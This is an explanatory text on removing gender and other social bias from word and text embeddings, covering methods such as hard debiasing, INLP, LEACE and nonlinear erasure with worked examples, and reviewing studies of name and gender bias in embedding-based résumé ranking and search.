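Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed hard debiasing in the same paper where they identified the gender direction. The method edits trained vectors, so it doesn't require retraining the embedding.

The first step is to find the gender direction g by principal component analysis, as described earlier. The analysis uses the deviation of each word from the average μᵢ of its pair i:

C = Σ over pairs i, Σ over words w in pair i of (w − μᵢ)ᵀ(w − μᵢ) / 2

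If the only pair is man = (1, 0, 0) and woman = (0, 1, 0), then g is (−1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction used in the earlier examples.

The next step, neutralising, subtracts the gender component from every word that should be neutral and rescales the result to length one:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

For engineer = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5), w · g is −0.141 and the component to subtract is (0.1, −0.1, 0). Subtracting it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The same step changes nurse from (0.4, 0.6, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). Both words now have a cosine of 0.577 with "man" and with "woman", so their WEAT associations have changed from +0.228 and −0.228 to zero.

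Neutralising is not enough for pairs that differ in other ways too. Suppose grandfather is (0.8, 0, 0.6) and grandmother is (0, 1, 0). The neutralised engineer has a cosine of 0.81 with grandfather but only 0.58 with grandmother, because the grandfather vector also has a large third entry. The last step, equalising, removes such differences. It takes the pair's average μ, subtracts its gender component μ_g to get ν, and gives both words this shared part plus opposite gender components:

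new w = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

Here w_g is the part of w along the gender direction. "Grandfather" becomes (0.95, −0.05, 0.3) and "grandmother" becomes (−0.05, 0.95, 0.3), and "engineer" has a cosine of 0.69 with each. A neutralised word always has the same cosine with both words in an equalised pair, because the pair differs only along g and the neutralised word has no component along g. Without subtracting μ_g, "male" and "female" would end up with the same vector in the news embedding, because both lie on the female side of zero.

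Someone also has to decide which words are neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 218 gender-specific words from dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find more among the embedding's three million entries. The classifier was not very reliable, with an F1 score of 62.7 in testing. The final list had 6,449 gender-specific words, and the method treats all other entries as neutral.

Hard debiasing cut the share of stereotyped pairs among the 150 best she–he analogies from 19% to 6%. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to x" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The vectors remained useful. Scores on two word-similarity tests changed from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and accuracy on analogies stayed at 57.0%.

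Equalising can erase useful differences between paired words. For example, "grandfather" has a meaning in "to grandfather a regulation" that "grandmother" lacks. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore also offered a soft version, which balances reducing bias against keeping the original similarities between words, but it was less effective at removing stereotypes.

### Confining gender to one coordinate

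Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, objected that hard debiasing passes on any mistakes in the list of neutral words and deletes gender information that some fields, such as medicine, need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains GloVe vectors so that gender information collects in the last entry of each vector, which users can keep or drop.

Write w_g for the last entry and w_a for the rest. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

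J = J_G + 0.8 J_D + 0.8 J_E

J_G is GloVe's ordinary training error. The other two terms separate out gender:

J_D = −|Σ w_g over male words − Σ w_g over female words|

J_E = Σ (v · w_a)² over neutral words

The loss term J_D falls as words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition move apart in the last entry of their vectors. The term J_E penalises neutral words for any component along the gender direction v in their other entries. This direction is the average difference between the vectors of male and female words in a list of pairs, and the program recomputes it at the start of each pass through the data.

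GN-GloVe reduced occupation words' projections on the gender direction less than hard debiasing did. Their average size was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe was better at distinguishing word pairs that differ in gender by definition from pairs that reflect a stereotype. Each of 440 test questions had four pairs, such as waiter–waitress, doctor–nurse, dog–cat and cup–lid, and the embedding was used to pick the one that best matched he–she. GN-GloVe picked the definitional pair, waiter–waitress in this example, 97.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% after hard debiasing and 80.2% for ordinary GloVe. However, most of the definitional pairs had appeared in GN-GloVe's training lists, and it scored 75% on the 40 questions where they had not.

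Zhao and colleagues also tested pronoun resolution on the hard sentences of WinoBias. The table gives F1 scores.

| Vectors | Pro-stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Gap | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 76.2 | 46.0 | 30.2 | 66.5 |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 70.6 | 54.9 | 15.7 | 66.2 |
| GN-GloVe | 72.4 | 51.9 | 20.5 | 66.2 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender entry | 70.0 | 53.9 | 16.1 | 65.9 |

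Unlike in the earlier WinoBias experiment, the first two rows use the same GloVe vectors, trained on Wikipedia, and hard debiasing alone halves the gap. The remaining half is evidence that the system also learns the stereotype from sources other than the word vectors, and gender-swapped training data addresses that half.

GN-GloVe's main practical drawback is that it requires training word vectors from scratch. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) points out that it therefore cannot be applied to pre-trained vectors.

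### Race and age as well as gender

Subtracting a direction works for other attributes too, but the drawbacks add up with each one. *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) uses a variant called partial projection. It shrinks the bias component most in words that have a lot of other meaning, so "nurse" changes more than "woman" and nobody has to list the neutral words.

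They ranked occupations by similarity to each of two groups and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Removing gender, race and age together raised agreement from 0.83 for gender, 0.69 for race and 0.30 for age to 0.99 for all three. A second measure, based on analogies, gave mixed results. The table shows how the removal affected the quality of the vectors. The analogy columns give the share of correct answers, and the similarity columns give correlations with human ratings.

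| Removed | Google analogies | MSR analogies | WS353 similarity | RG-65 similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gender | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Gender and race | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Gender, race and age | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Warmth and competence | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The last row is their own proposal. Social psychologists have argued that stereotypes of most groups vary along two dimensions, how warm and how competent people think the group is. Omrani and colleagues removed those two dimensions using pairs such as sociable–unsociable and able–unable, which don't name any group. Agreement between the rankings rose almost as much, to between 0.95 and 0.97, and the vectors lost less quality than when all three group directions were removed. But every score still fell, and warmth and competence are also part of what many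 ordinary words mean.

### What a classifier can still find

In the worked example, "engineer" is at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) after neutralising and "nurse" is at (0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so the third entry still separates them. Their cosine similarity hardly changed, rising from 0.30 to 0.33. If other stereotypically female jobs also had a negative third entry, they would remain close to "nurse", and a program could sort the jobs by gender stereotype without using "he" or "she".

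Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the same thing happens in real embeddings. They argued that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. Debiasing changes how words relate to "he" and "she" but leaves most other pairs of words about as similar as before. For example, "nurse" moves away from "she" but remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

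They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the debiased vectors into two groups without any labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others, using a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries.

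| Test | Original word2vec | Hard-debiased | Original GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier guesses original bias | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation of a word's original bias with its neighbours' | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

WEAT also detected bias after debiasing. When the test used men's and women's first names instead of words like "he" and "she", the associations with career and family, with maths and arts, and with science and arts remained statistically significant in both debiased embeddings. The weakest result was for science and arts after hard debiasing (p = 0.047).

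This remaining information may not all be about gender. The most female-biased words in the news embedding included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "petite", and the most male-biased included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". A classifier could separate many of these by topic, since clothing and sport are different subjects. The third entry in the worked example could likewise reflect the difference between hospitals and machines. After debiasing, "chemist" will still be close to "physicist", as it should be, because the words have related meanings.

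Gonen and Goldberg were more worried about what software could do with the information. A résumé filter trained on biased decisions could learn to mark down résumés containing one stereotypically female word and extend the penalty to words with nearby vectors, without using a word for "woman". This harm could occur whether the vectors cluster because of gender or because of topics associated with gender.

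Their results are compatible with the narrower gap in pronoun resolution because WinoBias tests the link between an occupation and "he" or "she", which hard debiasing changes. A filter that compares occupations, hobbies and skills with one another relies on links that hard debiasing leaves mostly intact.

### Removing one direction after another

One response was to stop choosing the direction by hand. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find it. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. A linear classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total is above a threshold. INLP then removes the direction of the weights, a:

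new x = x − (a · x) a / ‖a‖²

Now a · x is zero for every vector, so that classifier makes the same prediction for all of them. But another direction may still predict gender, so INLP trains a new classifier on the new vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group. This is a form of concept erasure, changing vectors so that a stated class of predictors can no longer predict an attribute.

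In the worked example, a second round would find and remove the third entry, leaving both engineer and nurse as (0.5, 0.5, 0). This would remove the bias, but also every difference between the two words. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so two occupations can still differ after several rounds, but there is still a risk of removing differences in meaning along with the bias.

After 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. The words no longer clustered by gender, and none of the three WEAT tests found a significant association. Removing just ten INLP directions lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing the ten hand-picked difference vectors used by Bolukbasi's team left it at 80.7%. INLP also raised the correlation with human ratings on one word-similarity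 benchmark from 0.373 to 0.489.

However, INLP does not protect against nonlinear predictors. A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered a word's original gender bias with 85.0% accuracy. Occupations also kept many of their old neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tested what happens when the attribute being removed helps with the task. They trained a classifier to tell happy from sad tweets and varied how many of each were in African American English. With an even mix, INLP barely changed accuracy (76% to 75%) and slightly narrowed the gap in hit rates between dialects, from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Guessing from dialect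 alone would be right 80% of the time in that data, so much of the lost accuracy probably came from relying on dialect, which the classifier should not have done.

Many rounds of projection may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection based on the averages of the two groups hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The single projection also changed words' neighbours less, although INLP gave better WEAT scores.

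### LEACE and the equal-means theorem

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one step can be enough. Let x be a vector and z the attribute. According to their theorem, no linear predictor of z can beat the best constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every group has the same mean vector:

mean(x | z = i) = mean(x) for every group i

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For convex losses, which include the standard ones for training classifiers, the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average of the individual predictions' losses.

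The proof in one direction is short. Take any linear predictor b + Ax. By convexity, its average loss within a group is at least the loss it would have if everyone in the group had the group's mean vector. If all the groups have the same mean m, then

average loss of (b + Ax) ≥ average loss of (b + Am)

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, since b + Am is the same for everyone. So no linear predictor can do better than a constant. Conversely, if a constant is the best possible guess under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, then changing the weights A slightly cannot lower the loss. The derivative of the loss must therefore be zero, which requires equal means.

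Many transformations make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the vectors least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

It subtracts the overall mean μ and whitens the vectors with W = Σ^(−1/2), as in the corrected WEAT scores. P then picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. With two groups whose means differ by δ, and Σ invertible, it simplifies to

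r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ]

An example with four invented people shows how this differs from deleting a direction. The women's mean is (1, 0) and the men's is (−1, 0), so their difference is δ = (2, 0).

| | Original | First entry deleted | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman 2 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
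| Man 2 | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods give women and men the same mean, (0, 0). Deleting the first entry changes the vectors by an average squared distance of 2, while LEACE changes them by only 1. The two entries are correlated, so LEACE can use the second entry to preserve part of the first.

LEACE also removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues tried to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE did so by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without erasing all of the information.

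Both teams tested their methods on the online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected. The gap in the table is the root mean square, over the 28 occupations, of the difference between women's and men's hit rates. The last column is the correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women.

| Method and vectors | Occupation accuracy | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, fastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
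| INLP, BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
| LEACE, BERT | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 | 0.867 → 0.392 |
| LEACE, BERT, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 | – |

LEACE halved the gap but lowered accuracy by two points. Refitting the occupation classifier to the erased vectors then undid about two thirds of the improvement. A linear model still couldn't predict gender across the biographies as a whole, but the classifier again treated women and men in the same occupation differently. A developer who erases gender from an embedding before sharing it therefore can't assume the benefit will last when someone trains a new model on it.

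The theorem does not cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose that after erasure two women have the values −3 and 3 on some entry and two men have −1 and 1. Both means are zero, but squaring the values gives 9 for the women and 1 for the men, which reveals everyone's gender. Selecting people with values above 2 would also select only women, so equal means do not ensure equal selection. The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the formula, and the means may differ slightly on new data.

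### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training tries to block nonlinear predictors as well. It involves three networks. An encoder turns the text into a vector, a second network uses the vector for the main task, and a third, the adversary, tries to guess the sensitive attribute from the same vector. The adversary trains to reduce its own error, while the encoder trains to reduce

task loss − λ · adversary's loss

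so the encoder does better when the adversary does worse. The setting λ determines how much task performance to give up for this.

Adversarial training is often implemented with gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015 to adapt models to new kinds of data. Training a neural network involves working backwards from an error to calculate how each internal number contributed to it. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes vectors forward unchanged, but multiplies the correction signal by −λ on the way back. Suppose that increasing one of the encoder's numbers would raise the task loss at a rate of 0.2 and the adversary's loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the combined rate is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training increases the number. This makes the encoder slightly worse at its task, but makes the attribute harder for the adversary to guess.

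This method doesn't guarantee that the attribute is removed, because the encoder learns to hide it from one particular adversary and another may still detect it. Ravfogel and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and Goldberg in 2018, in which the attribute seemed protected by the end of training but new classifiers of the same design could often still extract it. They also describe adversarial methods as notoriously hard to train. Because the method needs a main task, it does not suit word vectors that people will use for many purposes. Developers have tried it on CVs, where the task is clear.

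### Erasure against nonlinear predictors

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method could hide an attribute from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the vectors, unless one knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form. More recent work has tried to get as close as possible to hiding the attribute without damaging the vectors.

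*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the maximum amount of information that vectors can keep once all information about the attribute is removed, and proposes a function for perfect erasure. The guarantee assumes that the vectors take a finite number of values and that their distribution is known. That distribution is hard to estimate from little data.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested older methods against several nonlinear classifiers. On BERT vectors fine-tuned for the biographies, even the best of those methods left gender predictable 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of encoders to reduce a measure of dependence called HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion), estimated from n people as

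HSIC = trace(K H L H) / n²

K contains the similarities between each pair of people's vectors, L contains the similarities between their attributes, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when people of the same gender tend to have similar vectors. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent, in which case even a nonlinear model could not use the vectors to predict the attribute better than chance.

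Obliviator reduced gender prediction to chance, but it also lowered the accuracy of occupation prediction. The size of this loss depended on the model, and it was mild for vectors from the language model DeepSeek when occupation labels were available during erasure. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off partly reflects how a particular model mixes gender with occupation, and not only a real-world link between the two.

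Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, kept more of the useful information. Their encoder turns a vector x into an erased vector z. A decoder then receives z together with the person's gender and tries to rebuild x. Training minimises

‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ · HSIC(z, gender)

The decoder is given the gender, so z does not need to contain it, but z needs to contain everything else. They prove that if the decoder rebuilds x perfectly and z is independent of gender, then z retains as much information about x as any gender-free vector can. The table compares the two methods on the biographies, at settings where classifiers could predict gender about equally well from either method's output. Obliviator's range covers versions without and with access to the occupation labels.

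| Vectors from | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

With BERT, 56% is roughly what a classifier would get by always guessing the more common gender. These are the best results so far, but they come from testing classifiers, and the proof does not strictly apply to them. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, but in the biographies gender is clearly related to occupation. It also describes an ideal end point that training may not reach. Simai and colleagues found in a simulation that small departures from independence did little harm, and they say that erasure does not guarantee fairness.

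### When the attribute and the task go together

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if a task and an attribute are associated, no useful linear score can be free of the attribute both over the whole population and among people with the same task label. Because gender and occupation are associated, no improvement in training can remove this limit.

Suppose that in some data 90% of the women and 10% of the men are nurses, and everyone else is an engineer. A score that gives every nurse 1 and every engineer 0 treats women and men in the same job identically. But its mean is 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men, and after LEACE the two means must be equal. If the difference between nurses and engineers stays at 1 within each gender, the only way to achieve this is to shift women's scores down by 0.8 relative to men's:

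| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Engineers | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Both means are now 0.5. But male nurses score higher than female nurses, and a female nurse scores only slightly higher than a male engineer. Erasing gender from the whole population has introduced a gender difference within each job and made the score less useful for distinguishing the jobs. This could explain why the gap between women and men in the same occupation widened again when Belrose and colleagues refitted their classifier.

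The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasure. If a vector is independent of gender but still informative about occupation, it must reveal something about gender among people in the same occupation. The conflict also arises with SPLINCE, a method that erases the attribute while preserving the vectors' covariance with the task.

He and colleagues therefore developed TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that equalises the group means separately for each task label. In the example, it would make female and male nurses alike on average, and female and male engineers alike, but would keep the overall association between gender and occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues did something similar in 2020 by training each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. This may partly explain why INLP's gap on the biographies was smaller than LEACE's after refitting, though INLP also removed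 far more directions.

The tests of TC-LEACE used images, not words. In one, the task was to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube had a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After ordinary LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, and the tube was about as hard to detect as it was after LEACE. To use TC-LEACE, a developer has to know the task in advance and have labels for it, which is possible for a hospital's X-ray software but not for a general-purpose embedding that anyone can download.

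## Do current text embedding models carry bias into hiring and search?

Text embedding models do carry bias into simulated hiring and search. When researchers change only the name on a résumé or a gendered word in a web page, the similarity score changes, and sometimes the ranking does too. Which group benefits depends on the model, the names and the length of the text. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, so it shows how the software behaves but gives much less information about who gets hired.

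### The same résumé under different names

Wilson and Caliskan adapted Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, replacing the employers with software. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, in nine occupations ranging from chief executive to secondary school teacher, and put a name at the top of each résumé. The surname was always Williams, which Black and White Americans have in almost equal numbers. They used 120 first names that people associate with Black women, Black men, White women or White men.

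The three text embedding models were E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. In April 2024 they were the best large open models for finding documents, but all three derive from one language model, Mistral 7B, and may share its associations. For each job description, the software ranked every version of every résumé from that occupation by cosine similarity, averaged over ten wordings of the search instruction, and shortlisted the top 10%. Every group had the same résumés, so a model unaffected by names would shortlist all groups equally often. Wilson and Caliskan ran one significance test for each combination of model and occupation, for a total of 27 tests per comparison.

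| Comparison (first / second) | First favoured | Second favoured | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men's / women's names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White women / White men | 25.9% | 18.5% | 55.6% |

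(The first row contains an error, because one test in 27 is 3.7%. White names won 23 tests, and the other four must divide between Black names and no difference.)

Black men did worst. The models favoured White men over them in every test and Black women over them in two thirds.

The gender result is less certain. The models favoured men's names in more tests when the races were combined, but they favoured women's names in more tests within each race. These comparisons used different pools of résumés, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make a general preference for men doubtful. In the combined comparison, the three tests that favoured women's names all used GritLM, and one was for engineers, only 15% of whom are women in the United States. Unlike static word embeddings, these preferences did not follow the labour market closely. Wilson and Caliskan conclude that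 the models treat White and male as a default instead of applying stereotypes about particular occupations.

The percentages show how often a difference was statistically detectable, not how many shortlist places were lost because of it. With more than three million comparisons, even a small difference can be detectable. The tests also treat shortlisted résumés as independent observations, although the same 80 names recur with every résumé and job description. If a model happened to give "Grant" a high score, the tests would count that one quirk hundreds or thousands of times.

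### Why length and name frequency change the result

Wilson and Caliskan repeated the tests with documents that contained only a name and a job title. The models favored women's names in 33.3% of the tests, up from 11.1%, and men's names in 51.9%, the same as before. They favored Black names in 33.3%, and the share favoring White names fell to 62.9%.

Names probably matter more in short documents because they make up a larger share of the text. The average résumé had 1,154 tokens, only a few of them from the name, so the vector mostly reflects skills and experience. In a document with only a name and a title, the name may be half the text. However, this doesn't explain why the additional wins went to women's and Black names.

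The choice of names mattered even more. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the corresponding Black men's names, because White Americans outnumber Black Americans by roughly that ratio. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names about as frequent as the Black ones, the result reversed: 51.9% of the tests favored Black names and 22.2% favored White names.

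A language model learns a rare name from less text, so frequency could affect a name's vector regardless of the race it suggests. But the second test also replaced every White name except Courtney, swapping names like John, Sarah and Nicholas for Timmy, Donny, Ethel and Wilbert. Some of the new names are nicknames or old-fashioned, which might also lower their scores. The frequencies are rough too, since the counts for "May", "Hope" and "Grant" presumably include their use as ordinary words.

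The main test is closer to what would happen on an employer's shortlist if White applicants tend to have more common names. The second test comes closer to testing race alone, and it does not support the idea that the models prefer White names as such. Name frequency does not explain why Black women did better than Black men, because the Black women's names on the list were mostly rarer.

### Small shifts in score

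*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) examines how much small changes in score alter a shortlist. The researchers, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, had language models invent 100 candidates and ranked them for five jobs by cosine similarity. They then added one cue at a time about a candidate's sex, age, place of residence, language or disability.

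The average score rose by 0.001 to 0.007, depending on the cue. But candidates moved by four or five places on average in a ranking of 100, and 8% to 16% of those in the top ten dropped out. Adding any sentence to a résumé might cause some reshuffling, so these changes are not necessarily discrimination. Yashwant and colleagues present the figures as a worked example of their method, not as an audit of a system in use.

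### Deleting gender from the text

An employer could delete names and other clues from résumés, a step researchers call scrubbing, before computing the vectors. Amazon tried something similar with an experimental recruiting tool. According to Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, the company began work in 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars. The software was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon edited it to treat these terms neutrally, but this did not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways. For example, it favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon had disbanded the team by early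 2017.

Dastin's five anonymous sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people. Dastin describes 500 models that recognised about 50,000 terms but doesn't mention embeddings, so the case isn't evidence about them, though it shows what can go wrong when software learns from a company's past applicants.

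Real résumés contain many clues of this kind. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* matched 174,000 men's résumés with 174,000 women's of similar experience, education and skills, so that a classifier couldn't simply infer gender from the type of job. The table shows how well classifiers could still tell them apart. The score is the probability that, given a random woman's résumé and a random man's, a classifier rates the woman's as more likely to be a woman's, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

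| Removed from the résumés | Classifier's input or type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word counts | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word counts | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word counts | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word counts | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a contextual model | 0.82 |
| The same | word2vec | 0.68 |
| The same | word2vec, hard-debiased | 0.67 |
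| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird detected more clues to gender than word counts did. The words it associated with women included "ballet", "volunteered" and "Wellesley" (a women's college), and those it associated with men included "forklift" and "inspected". Deleting such words at first had little effect on the accuracy of software that predicted which applicants would get a callback, but accuracy dropped once the gender score fell below about 0.7. The last two rows probably understate the remaining clues, because the researchers did not retrain BigBird after deleting the words, and a retrained version might use other clues.

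Hard debiasing lowered the score only from 0.68 to 0.67, which is consistent with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that most of the information about gender remains after debiasing.

### Scrubbing compared with adversarial training

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) compared scrubbing with adversarial training, which used gradient reversal to make gender harder to predict. They worked with 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a short biography and separate entries for details such as education, experience and languages. They turned the biographies into vectors with nine embedding models, including GloVe, fastText and two commercial models from OpenAI.

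A neural network identified gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy from the original CVs, whose biographies contained names and pronouns. After scrubbing, accuracy was between 74.5% and 80.2%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was highest with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. But the network also received the separate CV entries, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys did not report its accuracy with those alone. Some of the remaining accuracy may therefore come from these entries rather than the embeddings.

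They then trained software to score applicants. The dataset has two sets of scores, one unbiased and one with a deliberate gender bias. They trained on the biased set because employers rarely have unbiased records. To see who was left out, they counted how many of the 100 best candidates by the unbiased scores also made the software's top 100. The published percentages imply that the unbiased top 100 had 49 men and 51 women. The table averages the results over the nine embedding models, except in the last column, which gives the smallest and largest gap.

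| Biographies | Training | Best men found | Best women found | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 93% | 40% | 49 to 63 |
| Original | Adversarial | 91% | 61% | 19 to 45 |
| Scrubbed | Ordinary | 82% | 66% | 9 to 21 |
| Scrubbed | Adversarial | 88% | 69% | 11 to 25 |

With the original text and ordinary training, only about 22 of the software's top 100 candidates were women. Scrubbing the text added about 13 more of the best women and removed about six of the best men. It narrowed the gap between women and men more than adversarial training did. Combining the two methods found more of the best candidates of both sexes than scrubbing alone, but it narrowed the gap for only five of the embedding models and widened it for the other four. A single candidate changes the result by about two percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

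The bias in this experiment came from the training scores, not from the embeddings. The embeddings made it easier for the software to reproduce that bias, because it could infer from them who was a man. Wilson and Caliskan, in contrast, used embedding models to rank résumés without training on any hiring decisions, so the differences they found must come from the models themselves.

### Fine-tuning and a misleading p-value

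Developers often adapt a general embedding model to a particular field by training it further (fine-tuning). *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) examined whether this changes gender bias, using six versions of the multilingual models E5 and LaBSE and the biographies from *Bias in Bios*. For each occupation, Yadav computed the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a lower average as a sign of more bias.

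The most useful part of the paper is its correction of a statistical error. An initial analysis compared two models by treating every pair of a man's and a woman's biography as a separate observation. The largest occupation alone has about 290 million such pairs, and the test gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference of only 0.0046. But the pairs are not independent, because each biography appears in thousands of them. Just 100 men and 100 women would produce 10,000 pairs. The corrected analysis treats each of the 28 occupations as one observation and uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 28 differences between two models by size and checks whether positive or negative differences dominate.

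Yadav compared two kinds of fine-tuning. Training E5 to classify pairs of texts as relevant or irrelevant to each other made no detectable difference (p = 0.218). Knowledge distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's outputs, lowered the average cosine from 0.776 to 0.599. The average fell in all 28 occupations (p = 7.45 × 10⁻⁹, the smallest value possible with 28 observations).

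Yet this result did not survive re-centring, which means subtracting the average vector from all the others. The difference became unstable and sometimes reversed. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the men's vectors average (0.1, 0.87) and the women's average (−0.1, 0.87). If all the individual vectors have length one, the average cosine between men and women is the dot product of these two averages:

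(0.1 × −0.1) + (0.87 × 0.87) = 0.747

If fine-tuning shrinks the shared second entry to 0.6, the result drops to 0.35, even though the difference between men and women is unchanged. With re-centring, the dot product of the averages is −0.01 both before and after fine-tuning. A lower cosine can therefore occur just because all the biographies have spread out. Crowded vectors cause the same problem for WEAT.

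Yadav still concludes that distillation increases bias, partly because of results on StereoSet, which tests whether a sentence is more similar to a stereotyped continuation or to one that goes against the stereotype. The distilled version of the base model had a higher bias score than the original on professions (0.0129 against 0.0018) but a lower one on race (−0.0004 against 0.0094). These mixed results come from 24 significance tests, with no correction for the number of tests. Yadav also did not measure rankings, so the paper can't show whether a recruiter would see different candidates.

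### How a gendered word changes a search result

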